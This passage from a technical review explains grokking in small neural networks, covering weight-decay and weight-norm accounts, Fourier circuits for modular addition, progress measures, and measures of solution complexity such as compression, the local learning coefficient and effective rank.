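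The exponents probably do not carry over to other set-ups. Doubling the width of Song and Ye's transformers roughly quadruples the number of parameters, which makes generalisation 4.7 times faster by their formula but only 1.2 times faster by Kataria's. A power law in D also seems to fail for small training sets. By Kataria's formula, cutting the share of data from 30% to 25% should make the wait only 1.45 times longer, but on Power and colleagues' table of rearrangements it became five to eight times longer. Kataria's smallest share was 30%, so the experiment may have missed the steepest part of the curve.

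Weight decay also affected whether the networks generalised at all. Nearly all runs did with λ at 1 or more, but fewer than 60% did at 0.1. Kataria conjectures a critical strength near 1, below which memorising is stable. However, many runs below that strength did generalise, and by the formula training is 4.4 times slower at 0.1 than at 1, so some of the failures may only have needed longer. Google's PAIR research group found a more complicated progression when it trained over a thousand small models on a simple task. With too little weight decay, the models only memorised. With more, they generalised after a delay, and with still more, they generalised immediately. With too much, they learned nothing.

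### Waiting for the weights to shrink

If weight decay drives the change, the delay might simply be the time the weights take to shrink. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark had similarly proposed in *Omnigrok* that a network that starts with large weights memorises quickly but generalises only after its weight norm has fallen to an intermediate range.

Truong and colleagues turned the idea into a formula. Let V be the squared weight norm. Weight decay alone would multiply V by about e^(−2ηλ) at each step. They used AdamW, a common optimiser with weight decay, whose other updates partly counteract the shrinking, so V falls at only a fraction κ of that rate. If the jump comes when V has fallen from its value at memorisation, V_mem, to a threshold V*, then

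delay ≈ ln(V_mem / V*) / (2κηλ)

In their main set-up, addition modulo 97 with η = 0.001 and λ = 1, V_mem was about 11,900. They estimated V* as 2,501 and κ as 0.252, which gives a logarithm of 1.56 and a predicted delay of about 3,100 steps. In nearly identical runs, the networks memorised at around step 200 and generalised at around step 3,000.

Truong and colleagues estimated the two constants from ten runs with one combination of learning rate, weight decay and prime. They then used those constants to predict the delay in 26 other runs. The delays varied 41-fold, and the average prediction error was 17.7%. That is about as good as possible, because repeated runs with identical settings differ by around 20%. The average error rose to 23.3% when they included another architecture and other primes, and it reached 67% for p = 53. Every run in the comparison eventually generalised, so the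 test covers only the timing of the jump.

In the example just given, the norm (the square root of V) falls to 46% of its value at memorisation, which agrees well with Kataria's measurements. In 14 runs with a clear delay, Kataria found that the median norm at generalisation was 42% of its value at memorisation. The norm at memorisation did not predict how long a run would take, but runs whose norm fell faster generalised sooner. The two results differ, however, on how strongly the delay depends on η and λ. For a given V_mem, Truong and colleagues' formula makes the delay inversely proportional to both, while Kataria found a much weaker dependence, with exponents of 0.50 and 0.64.

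### Does the weight norm cause the jump?

To test whether shrinking weights cause the jump, which agreement in timing can't show, Truong and colleagues intervened at the moment of memorisation. They used three runs for each condition. All three runs without an intervention generalised. None did within 30,000 steps when they rescaled the weights after every step to keep the norm constant, and none did when they switched off weight decay.

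In a further test, they multiplied all the weights by 0.9 once, which cut V by 19%. If the norm alone set the delay, the formula would put the jump about 420 steps earlier. The median change was 80 steps later, with a 95% interval from 353 steps earlier to 419 later. Three runs are too few to rule out a small effect, but there is no sign that shrinking the weights made the jump come sooner.

Truong and colleagues explain this by separating the size of the weights from their direction. Multiplying every weight by the same number scales all the logits together and leaves the network's answers almost unchanged. To answer differently, the network has to change the weights relative to one another. They measured this change as the angle between the current weights and those at memorisation. In the runs that generalised, the angle had reached about 47° at the jump, while in the runs with a frozen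 norm or no weight decay it stayed near 12°. Weight decay seems to matter because it lets the direction change as the weights shrink, and the norm then indicates how far that process has gone.

Formulas that predict the delay from a falling weight norm work only in some set-ups. The weight norm of Kumar and colleagues' network rose while it grokked, so no such formula could have predicted when it would generalise. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the correlation between weight norm and grokking as widely observed but its causal role as unclear. Measurements of the learned solution's complexity give further reason for doubt.

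### A delayed jump without memorising

All these accounts begin with a network that has fitted its training set, but a similar-looking delay can occur in a network that has not. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, studied a three-layer linear network with 170 weights. It could not memorise their noisy training examples because a linear network can only multiply its inputs by fixed numbers and add the results.

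The delay comes from states in which the network has learned some features of the data but not others. The earlier toy case of three equal weights, in which each weight grew at the rate w², gives a simplified picture of such a trap. With weight decay the equation becomes

dw/dt = w² − λw

If w is greater than λ, the weight grows. If w is smaller, decay shrinks the weight back towards zero, even though a large weight would give a better result. Only a random push can then carry it over the barrier. In training, these pushes come from the random choice of examples in each batch.

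Ersoy and Wiesner started some networks in trapped states. A network with ordinary random starting weights learned both features of the data in about 10 epochs. One that started trapped with only the stronger feature stayed there for about 5,500 epochs, then abruptly learned the other. One that started trapped with neither feature took more than 10,000 epochs to learn both, in two separate jumps.

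The waiting times followed a law from physics for particles that escape over an energy barrier:

ln(waiting time) = constant + barrier height / noise level

where the noise level is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The fit was very close (R² = 0.991). A small change in the learning rate can therefore change the delay enormously, quite unlike the gentle power law that Kataria found.

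In one experiment, a trapped network was trained on only 25 examples to get closer to the usual grokking curve. Its training error fell quickly to a plateau while its test error stayed higher. After about 1,500 epochs the network escaped, and the test error dropped almost to the level of the training error. This is not grokking in the usual sense, where a network has already fitted its training set before the test error drops. Here the training error had never been near zero before the escape, and it fell again when the network escaped.

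The experiment is good evidence that a network can improve abruptly after a long wait without first reaching a memorising solution. It is much weaker evidence about the best-known examples of grokking, because the researchers had to place their networks in the trap, and networks with ordinary starting weights avoided it. The mechanism also depends on noise from random batches, whereas Nanda and colleagues, Truong and colleagues and Kataria all used the whole training set at every step.

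## Measuring the circuit that will generalise

Varma and colleagues propose that a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit both contribute to a network's logits. Nanda and colleagues measured the two contributions separately in their modular-addition network, but first they had to work out how the trained network adds.

### Adding on a circle

The network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by adding their angles. At frequency k, the number a has the angle

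w × a, where w = 2πk/113

so counting from 0 up to 113 goes round the circle exactly k times. This takes care of the remainder automatically, because 120 and 7 have the same angle.

The network's embedding, a learned table that turns each input symbol into a list of numbers, holds the cosine and sine of each angle. The later layers combine these according to two identities from school trigonometry:

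cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The final step gives every possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, which is 2, and a frequency of 1. Each step round the circle is 360/7 = 51.4 degrees, so 5 has an angle of 257.1 degrees and 4 has an angle of 205.7. They add up to 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the angle of 2. The first identity gives the same result from the stored cosines and sines:

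(−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22

which is the cosine of 102.9 degrees. The possible answers then get these scores:

| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With 113 possible answers, one wave does not separate the right answer clearly enough from the others. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 is 14 × 8 = 112 steps away on a circle of 113. That is almost a full turn, so it scores 0.998, when the right answer scores 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The network solves the problem by adding up waves at five "key frequencies", 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which reinforce each other at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores about 1.4, and one that is wrong by 16 scores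 about 2.6.

### Evidence from inside the network

Nanda and colleagues found the waves with a Fourier transform, which splits a table of numbers into waves of different frequencies. For 113 numbers there are 56 distinct frequencies. The embedding had noticeable strength at only six of them, and the later layers made significant use of five.

The matrix of weights from the network's 512 neurons to its logits could have used up to 113 independent directions. Nearly all of the matrix lay in just ten, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, and the remainder had less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. Along each of these ten directions, the neurons' combined activity closely followed the cosine or sine of w(a + b), which explained 93–98% of its variation. For 433 of the 512 individual neurons, a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in activity.

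A close fit does not prove that the network relies on these waves, so Nanda and colleagues also deleted parts of the computation:

| Change to the finished network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions between neurons and logits | 0.00000012 |
| Delete those ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |

The last figure is worse than the 4.7 a network would get by giving all answers equal probability. Deleting any one key frequency from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while deleting any of the other 51 did not. Deleting everything except the key frequencies even improved the network's performance, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise.

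Four more runs from different random starting points gave the same results, except that each network had its own three or four key frequencies. Together, the evidence from the weights, the neurons and the effect of removing parts leaves little doubt about how these networks add.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Applying the same deletions to earlier checkpoints gives two progress measures. Both start by splitting the logits into waves over all pairs of inputs, which produces 113 × 113 = 12,769 components for each possible answer.

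Restricted loss measures how well the generalising circuit performs on its own. Nanda and colleagues kept the constant component and the 20 components for the key frequencies, four for each. They set all the others to zero and computed the loss from what remained.

Excluded loss shows how much the network still relies on memorising to fit its training data. It is the loss on the training pairs after only the key frequencies are deleted. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so deleting a few hardly affects them. The loss therefore stays low while the network relies on memorising, and a rise is a sign of progress because it means the network is coming to rely on the circuit.

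A simplified case shows how the two measures can move while the training loss stays put. Suppose that on a training pair, the circuit raises the logit of the right answer by C above all the others, and memorising raises it by a further M. On an unseen pair, the circuit does the same, but memorising raises the logit of one wrong answer by M instead. With invented values:

| M | C | Training loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Answer to the unseen pair |
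|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0.0007 | 4.7 | 0.0007 | Wrong |
| 6 | 5 | 0.002 | 0.56 | 0.24 | Wrong |
| 1 | 11 | 0.0007 | 0.002 | 3.7 | Right |

### Three phases of training

In the real network, the two measures divided training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls with the training loss | High |
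| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Begins to fall | Rises | Flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Falls suddenly |

During the long plateau in test loss, the network is thus building the circuit that will later solve the task. Test accuracy jumps only during cleanup because the network's answers depend on its full logits. Before then, the waves at the key frequencies already add most to the logits of the right answers, but leftovers from memorising distort the total on unseen pairs, as in the middle row of the invented example. Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by scoring earlier checkpoints on the key frequencies alone, where accuracy rose earlier than it did for the full network.

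The circuit was not quite finished when cleanup began, since restricted loss continued to fall. Nanda and colleagues also tracked the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality and is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and close to 1 when a few have nearly all the strength. It rose slowly at first, then sharply during cleanup as the network removed its other frequencies. The sudden generalisation therefore came from both a stronger circuit and weaker interference.

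The reason cleanup is so fast is less certain. Nanda and colleagues speculate that each part of the circuit becomes more useful as the other parts improve, so progress accelerates, like the product of three growing weights in the earlier toy case. Meanwhile, weight decay shrinks the memorising weights, as in Varma and colleagues' account.

Excluded loss did not rise in a run without weight decay, where the network never generalised, so training for a long time is not enough by itself to raise it. But Nanda and colleagues showed only one typical run of this kind, which is too few to estimate how often the measure would give a false alarm.

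### From clocks to rearrangements

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them and a way to undo each one. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects also form a group, in which combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) showed that small networks handle many such groups with a more general version of the same algorithm.

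The general version replaces angles with matrices, square tables of numbers that can be multiplied together. A representation gives each element g a matrix ρ(g) in such a way that

ρ(a) ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

where ab is the result of combining a and b. The network scores each possible answer c by

tr(ρ(ab) ρ(c⁻¹))

where c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c, and tr, the trace, adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. If c is the right answer, the two matrices cancel to give the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the one from before.

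The simplest useful representation of the rearrangements is their sign, which is +1 if an even number of swaps produces the rearrangement and −1 if an odd number does. Multiplying the signs of two rearrangements gives the sign of their combination. Knowing that sign rules out half of the 120 possible answers but doesn't distinguish among the other 60. In their main network, Chughtai and colleagues found that the sign appeared in the logits around epoch 250, while a representation that assigns a different 4 × 4 matrix to each rearrangement appeared only around epoch 50,000. Together, the two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the finished network's logits. Deleting both raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.6.

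Restricted and excluded loss again showed phases of memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup, although these partly overlapped. Test performance jumped during cleanup, after restricted loss had begun to fall. In a separate run, the network learned its representations at different times and test performance improved in two jumps.

Chughtai and colleagues then examined networks of two architectures on seven groups, with four random starting points for each. All of them used the general algorithm, but their representations varied. In 50 runs on the rearrangements of five objects, the networks most often used two representations and sometimes more, and the representations differed between runs with the same architecture and training data. So even a researcher who knew the algorithm beforehand would not know which components to keep when computing restricted loss.

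### When neurons agree on a frequency

One possible way round this problem is to measure whether a network's neurons agree on a frequency, whichever it may be. Sivasankar (2026), in *Circuit Synchronization Precedes Generalization*, averaged each neuron's activity over all input pairs with the same sum and found the neuron's strongest frequency. The frequency synchronisation degree is then

FSD = (s − c) / (1 − c)

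where s is the share of neurons that have the most popular strongest frequency, and c is the share for each frequency if the neurons were spread evenly. For addition modulo 97 there are 48 frequencies, so c is about 0.02. If half of the neurons agree, the measure is 0.49, and if all of them do, it is 1.

In nine runs of two-layer transformers on modular addition, FSD reached 0.80 between 500 and 3,000 steps (1,722 on average) before test accuracy reached 95%. On multiplication, though, FSD didn't reach 0.80 until 10,000 steps after test accuracy jumped.

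Sivasankar has since withdrawn the main claims. The revised version, *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, no longer describes synchronisation as a cause of grokking or as its earliest available predictor. It also no longer relies on the modular-addition results, including the 1,722-step lead, after a reader pointed out inconsistent numbers in some of the original analyses.

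The signal on multiplication turned out to be late because of a measurement mistake. Sivasankar had grouped the input pairs by their sum instead of their product. Multiplying numbers becomes adding exponents if every number is written as a power of a suitable base. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5. When Sivasankar grouped the pairs by their product, the structure appeared earlier with the products ordered by these exponents than with them in numerical order in 59 of 60 networks. With the exponent ordering, it came before the jump by an average of 1,960 steps for multiplication modulo 59, 1,237 modulo 97 and 405 modulo 113. A flat or late curve can therefore mean that the researcher is measuring the wrong waves, even if the network is making progress.

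The revised version also tests whether the time of synchronisation can predict the time of the jump. In all 179 runs that grokked, across multiplication and six small groups, memorisation came before the jump, and in every task its average lead was longer than synchronisation's. A lead is therefore weak evidence on its own, because any quantity that changes while the network fits its training data will also change before the jump.

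Runs that synchronised early were hardly more likely to generalise early (a rank correlation of 0.18 within tasks). In eight of the nine tasks, the interval between synchronisation and the jump varied more than the time of the jump. Guessing the average jump time for the task would usually have produced smaller errors than waiting for synchronisation and adding the average interval. Sivasankar suggests that a useful predictor would have to track how the memorising solution decays as well as how the general one forms.

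### The problem of hindsight

Restricted and excluded loss track both of those processes, but they have a serious weakness as warning signals. Nanda and colleagues identified the key frequencies in the finished network before going back to its earlier checkpoints. During a live run, nobody would know which frequencies to keep. The researchers acknowledge that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that the measures are specific to small networks on one task. They also don't give a threshold for either measure at which the jump should follow.

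The missing frequencies are the easiest problem to fix. Nanda and colleagues also computed excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and took the highest value, which doesn't require a finished network. They report broadly similar curves. However, this method still requires knowing that the network will add using waves, which researchers had to take apart a finished network to discover. The discovery carries over well to group operations, where Chughtai and colleagues analysed one network by hand and then automated the analysis of the others. For a different kind of task, someone would first have to work out how the network solves it.

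Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, consider Fourier-based measures too complex to be practical and propose a simpler one. They argue that weight decay makes the embedding more uniform and that this, together with which examples are in the training set, determines whether the network generalises. They measure uniformity by the average distance between the embeddings of neighbouring numbers,

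MED = (1/p) Σ ‖φ(i + 1) − φ(i)‖

where φ(i) is the list of numbers that the embedding gives to i, p is the modulus, and the sum goes once round all the numbers. Computing this takes no knowledge of the key frequencies and no finished network.

Gu and colleagues report that this distance and the test loss change almost identically, so the distance describes the jump well but gives little warning of it. Its values are also hard to compare between networks. On a circle of radius 1, neighbouring numbers are 0.11 apart at frequency 2 and 1.98 apart at frequency 52, and Nanda and colleagues found both frequencies in networks that added almost perfectly. The distance also shrinks whenever weight decay makes the whole embedding smaller, regardless of how the numbers are arranged.

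A more general option is spectral entropy, which falls as a network's internal representation becomes concentrated in fewer directions. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) compares it with a measure of how closely the representation matches Fourier waves. In five runs that grokked between steps 9,200 and 26,500, the entropy fell as the match improved, with an average correlation of −0.82 before grokking. But in a network with a different architecture, the entropy fell without grokking, and the match with Fourier waves was only about 0.05 at the end of training. Spectral entropy can be calculated without knowing the task, but for the same reason it cannot show whether the directions that remain are useful for it.

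### Reading larger networks

Nanda and colleagues also suggested how their approach might carry over to large models. If researchers could fully explain a large model's behaviour, they could track the parts of each mechanism directly. If they could explain only fragments, they might still learn from small models what to look for in larger ones. Automated methods might also produce useful measures from mechanisms that no human understands.

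Two leading research teams now put less emphasis on fully explaining how models work. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand its models' mechanisms completely, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has moved towards work that it expects to help AI safety within 18 months. One reason is a concern that, as models grow more capable, their answers and written reasoning will reveal less of what goes on inside them. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), co-written by Neel Nanda, who led the modular-addition work.

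*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains why language models are harder to read than the addition network. One neuron can contribute to many unrelated computations. Large weights can also connect parts of the model that are never active together on real text, so a connection that looks important may do nothing useful. In the addition network, by contrast, most neurons followed a single frequency, and their weights to the logits had the same frequency.

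Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons can now be understood even in models with trillions of parameters, and that outdated architectures and weak tools made earlier networks look more tangled than they were. Even if this is right, understanding single neurons would be only a first step towards a measure like restricted loss, which also requires knowing how the neurons work together to solve a particular task.

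## Measuring how complex the learned solution is

A researcher can measure how complex a network's solution is without knowing how the network solves its task, which computing restricted loss requires. The idea is that a table of memorised answers needs a longer description than a rule. Listing the answers to the roughly 3,800 training pairs in Nanda and colleagues' modular-addition run takes about 26,000 bits, and each further pair adds 6.8 bits. The instruction "Add the two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113" takes 64 characters, or 512 bits at eight bits per character, and covers all 12,769 pairs. If a network first stores a table and then finds a rule, its complexity should rise during memorisation and fall as the rule takes over.

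DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, connect this idea to the minimum description length principle, which favours the model M that minimises

H(D | M) + C(M)

where C(M) is the length of the model's own description and H(D | M) is the number of bits needed to describe the data D with the model's help. A table brings H(D | M) down to zero, but its own description is as long as the data, so it saves nothing.

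Simplicity also comes with a mathematical guarantee. With probability 1 − δ, the error on new examples is at most

training error + √((K + 2 log K + log(1/δ)) / 2n)

where K is the length of the shortest program that describes the network and n is the number of training examples. The guarantee is weak for networks like these. With 2,554 training pairs, 20% of the table, the square root exceeds 1 once K passes about 5,100 bits, and the formula then allows any error at all. None of the networks that DeMoss and colleagues trained was simple enough to get a useful guarantee.

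### Compressing the weights

The size of a compressed file gives an upper limit on K. DeMoss and colleagues found that when a network's saved weights are compressed with a standard program such as bzip2, the file size stays almost constant throughout training, dipping only slightly around the time of generalisation. This method hardly works because much of what the weights contain is random detail left over from the starting point and from training, which does not compress.

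They therefore removed detail that the network did not need, a step they call coarse-graining. They first simplified each weight matrix. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value, and they kept only the strongest patterns. A matrix with 128 rows and 512 columns contains 65,536 numbers, while ten patterns take only 10 × (128 + 512) = 6,400. They then rounded the remaining numbers to multiples of some step size. If the loss on the training data has changed by less than a tolerance ε, bzip2 compresses the result. A search program tries many combinations of pattern count and step size and keeps the smallest file.

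DeMoss and colleagues applied this to small transformers that learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. In networks trained with weight decay or stronger restraints, complexity rose as they memorised and fell as they generalised. Without any restraint, complexity stayed high and the networks never generalised. The tolerance in these experiments, ε = 1, was generous enough that the probability a network gave to correct answers could fall from almost 100% to 37%. But the rise and fall in complexity also appeared at other tolerances.

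The rise and fall in measured complexity depends on good compression. The full procedure produced files 30 to 40 times smaller than bzip2 alone. With rounding but no simplified matrices, the files were about twice as large as with the full procedure, and the rise and fall disappeared in networks trained with ordinary weight decay on addition and subtraction. Like a flat accuracy curve, a flat complexity curve may therefore mean only that the measure is too crude.

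In *Grokking as Compression*, Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023) measured a network's complexity by estimating how many separate linear rules it used. They moved in a straight line between many pairs of inputs and checked whether the network's output also moved in a straight line. In a network learning addition modulo 31, the estimate from the first hidden layer fell steadily between memorisation and generalisation, while the estimates from the embedding and the second hidden layer levelled off soon after memorisation.

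A correct solution can also become more complex. On a task of comparing two five-digit binary numbers, the number of linear rules rose from about 15 to about 20 after the network had generalised, then fell again. Liu, Zhong and Tegmark suspect that the network switched between two correct methods, one with three cases per digit and one with four.

They also explain that the weight norm is a poor substitute for complexity, because a network that can only compute linear functions uses one linear rule no matter how large its weights are. The norm can also grow while a network groks, as it did in experiments by Kumar and colleagues and in *When Data Falls Short* (2025).

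### The area under the loss curve

Prequential coding estimates a network's description length from how it learned. Imagine a sender and a receiver who start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first batch of data using the network's current probabilities, and both then train on that batch. The sender encodes the second batch with the updated network, and so on. At the end, the receiver has both the data and the trained network. Subtracting what the data would cost under the final network leaves an estimate for the network itself:

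description length ≈ Σ (log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_final(Zᵢ))

where Zᵢ is the batch at step i and Pᵢ is the network just before it trains on that batch. On a graph, this is the area between the loss curve and its final level. Here are three invented runs of five batches, with losses in bits, assuming that the final network's loss on every batch equals the last value shown:

| Data | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 | Batch 5 | Area above final loss |
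|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Simple pattern | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Intricate pattern | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 + 3 + 1 = 9 |

The network learns nothing from the random data and learns the most from the intricate pattern, although it never predicts that pattern as well as the simple one.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build on this idea. They define epiplexity as the length of the program P that minimises

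|P| + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

among all programs that run within a fixed time limit, where |P| is the program's length and X is the data. The second term counts whatever still looks random to a program with that much time. To illustrate the measure, they trained language models to predict cellular automata, rows of cells that repeatedly change according to a fixed rule. Under one rule the loss quickly reached its minimum, under another it never improved, and under a third it fell slowly for as long as training went on. Only the third had high epiplexity. All three rules are equally short to write down, so the measure reflects what a learner with limited computing power can extract from the data, not how simply someone could generate them.

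Finzi and colleagues describe the area as a rough estimate, partly because it is a difference between two upper limits. Their more rigorous alternative trains a student network on examples generated by a teacher network and counts only the bits needed to correct the student's predictions. The area was typically several times larger than this count, though the two measures ranked datasets similarly. *Requential Coding* (2026) reports that the rigorous version takes about 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training.

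Prequential coding is hard to apply to grokking because it requires every batch to be new. A network that groks sees the same examples thousands of times, so after the first pass its training loss no longer measures how well it predicts new examples. Finzi and colleagues warn that this could matter whenever training and test loss diverge. The remedy is to train separate networks on increasingly large portions of the data and test each on the next portion, as *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) does. The resulting curve shows loss against the amount of data, not training time.

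Even that version would probably not distinguish a memorised table from a learned rule in the modular-addition run. If a network needs all 3,800 training pairs to find the rule and can only guess with fewer, sending the labels takes the full 26,000 bits. The final network then reproduces them with almost no extra bits, whether it has found the rule or memorised the pairs, so the estimate is the same in both cases. More data would separate the two, because each further label would take almost no bits with the rule and 6.8 bits with the table. Prequential length therefore depends on how many examples the network needed, and it can be far longer than the shortest description of what the network learned.

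The method suits large language models better, because they train on most of their text only a few times. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) uses the area under the loss curve to calculate an upper limit on how much information a language model can contain, regardless of how many weights it has.

### How precisely the weights have to be set

Another way to judge complexity is to ask how much the weights can change before the loss rises noticeably. A solution that tolerates many changes takes fewer bits to specify. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, consider the volume V(ε) of all nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as

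V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

where λ is the local learning coefficient. (In some cases the formula has an additional logarithmic factor.)

In a network with only two weights, if the loss is w₁² + w₂², the region where the loss is below ε is a disc with area πε. Halving ε halves the area, so λ is 1. If the loss is instead w₁²w₂⁴, it is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the other can vary freely. Halving ε then shrinks the area by only about 16%, and λ is 1/4. The coefficient also gives the number of additional bits needed to halve a small error, 1 bit in the first example and a quarter of a bit in the second. If the loss rose quadratically in every direction, each weight would contribute 1/2 to λ, so 2λ is roughly the number of weight directions that affect the loss.

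Nobody can compute this volume directly for a network with thousands of weights. Lau and colleagues instead start from the trained weights and take many small random steps that favour low loss, with a pull back towards the starting point. The estimate is

(n / ln n) × (average loss along the way − loss at the start)

where n is the number of training examples. With 3,800 examples, the factor is about 461, so an average rise of 0.1 in the loss gives an estimate of 46. If most changes are harmless, the loss barely rises and the estimate stays low.

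Lau and colleagues tested the estimate on an image classifier. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each training step over into the next) all lowered the coefficient and raised test accuracy. Training loss could not have shown this difference, because it had fallen to zero in most cases. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) connects the coefficient to compression by proving that the coefficient partly determines the length of a certain code for a model and its data.

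Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. They smoothed the resulting curve, marked the points where it briefly levelled off, and then looked for changes in the model between those points:

| Steps | What changed in the language model |
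|---|---|
| 0–900 | It learned which token usually follows the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common longer phrases and began to use word positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | The first part of a circuit for continuing repeated text formed |
| 8,500–17,000 | The rest of that circuit formed |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no major change |

The boundaries were meaningful, and runs from other random starting points had similar boundaries. The coefficient shows only that something has changed, so researchers still have to work out what.

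The coefficient can fall without the network generalising more broadly. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a small transformer to infer a linear relationship from examples in its input. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, its coefficient fell substantially. Its predictions kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Many weights in its normalisation layers had dropped to zero, which the researchers think explains part of the fall. They also say that existing theories of how networks develop do not account for stages in which complexity decreases.

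Estimating the coefficient takes some care. In theory it is defined only at a minimum of the loss, but Hoogland and colleagues applied the estimator throughout training and got stable results when the pull towards the starting point was strong enough. For a small network that learned addition modulo 53, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) used a five-by-five grid search to choose the settings for the random steps.

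In a toy grokking run, the estimated coefficient closely followed the test loss, although the estimate used only training data. But the weight norm, which takes one line of code to compute, moved in much the same way in similar runs, so the coefficient added little in this setting. The two can differ in more complicated networks.

### Effective rank

Effective rank is also cheap to compute. It estimates how many directions a weight matrix really uses, based on its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on. Each is first divided by their total, pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσ, and the effective rank is then

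exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Take two matrices with four singular values each:

| Singular values | Effective rank | Effective rank with squared singular values |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 10, 1, 1, 1 | 2.21 | 1.18 |

Both matrices have an ordinary rank of 4, but the second has a lower effective rank because one direction has grown to dominate it. The other directions are unchanged, which shows a weakness of the measure, since it can fall even when no direction has shrunk. Some researchers square the singular values first, which gives the strongest directions even more influence, so numbers from different papers are not always comparable.

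DeMoss and colleagues also tracked effective rank. It fell when their networks generalised and stayed high in those that never did. Combining weight decay, random noise in the weights and a penalty on the logarithm of effective rank produced the most compressible networks in their experiments. These results look like good support for the idea that generalising means finding a simpler solution, though two papers from 2026 show that the timing is more complicated.

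### The rank keeps falling after the jump

In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) trained multilayer perceptrons on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for up to 200,000 steps, long after they had generalised. These networks pass their input through successive layers of neurons and, unlike transformers, have no attention mechanism. In each run, Truong held the weight norm fixed, close to the value at which an unconstrained network generalises, and calculated the embedding's effective rank from its squared singular values.

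The rank at the jump was typically three to five times its final value. In the addition networks that generalised fastest, it fell from about 50 to about 7. Measuring the rank only at the jump could also make different solutions look nearly the same. Networks with the lowest norm reached only about 99% test accuracy, and their rank was 46 at the jump and 42 at the end. With a slightly higher norm, the rank was 48 at the jump but 12 at the end.

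The fixed norm did not cause this, because with ordinary weight decay the typical rank still fell after the jump, from 37 to 18 for addition and from 23 to 3 for a parity task. In a transformer without layer normalisation, the overstatement was smaller, at about 1.3 to 1.5 times.

Truong counted compression as complete once the rank had moved 90% of the way from its value at the jump to its final value. In the multilayer perceptrons, this typically happened 17,000 to 18,000 steps after test accuracy reached 90%, about as long as the networks had taken to reach that accuracy. The exact lag depends on the 90% cutoff, but it was always at least 10,000 steps.

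Layer normalisation, which rescales the activity inside a network to a standard range, changed how much of the compression came before the jump. Truong measured this as

(initial rank − rank at the jump) / (initial rank − final rank)

The share of the total fall in rank that had happened by the jump was 0.87 for a transformer without layer normalisation and 0.25 for the same transformer with it. If the rank started at 50 and ended at 10, it would be about 15 at the jump without layer normalisation and 40 with it. This comparison used few runs and only 60,000 steps, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than the exact numbers. Truong suspected that insensitivity to the scale of the input caused the difference, and set out a test in advance. The explanation failed that test, because rescaling the embedding alone left the share at 0.90.

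The final rank can also be misleading if training stops too early. In some perceptrons with weak weight decay, the rank levelled off at about 22 after the jump and then, much later, fell to about 4 as the weight norm doubled.

### Rank compression around the jump

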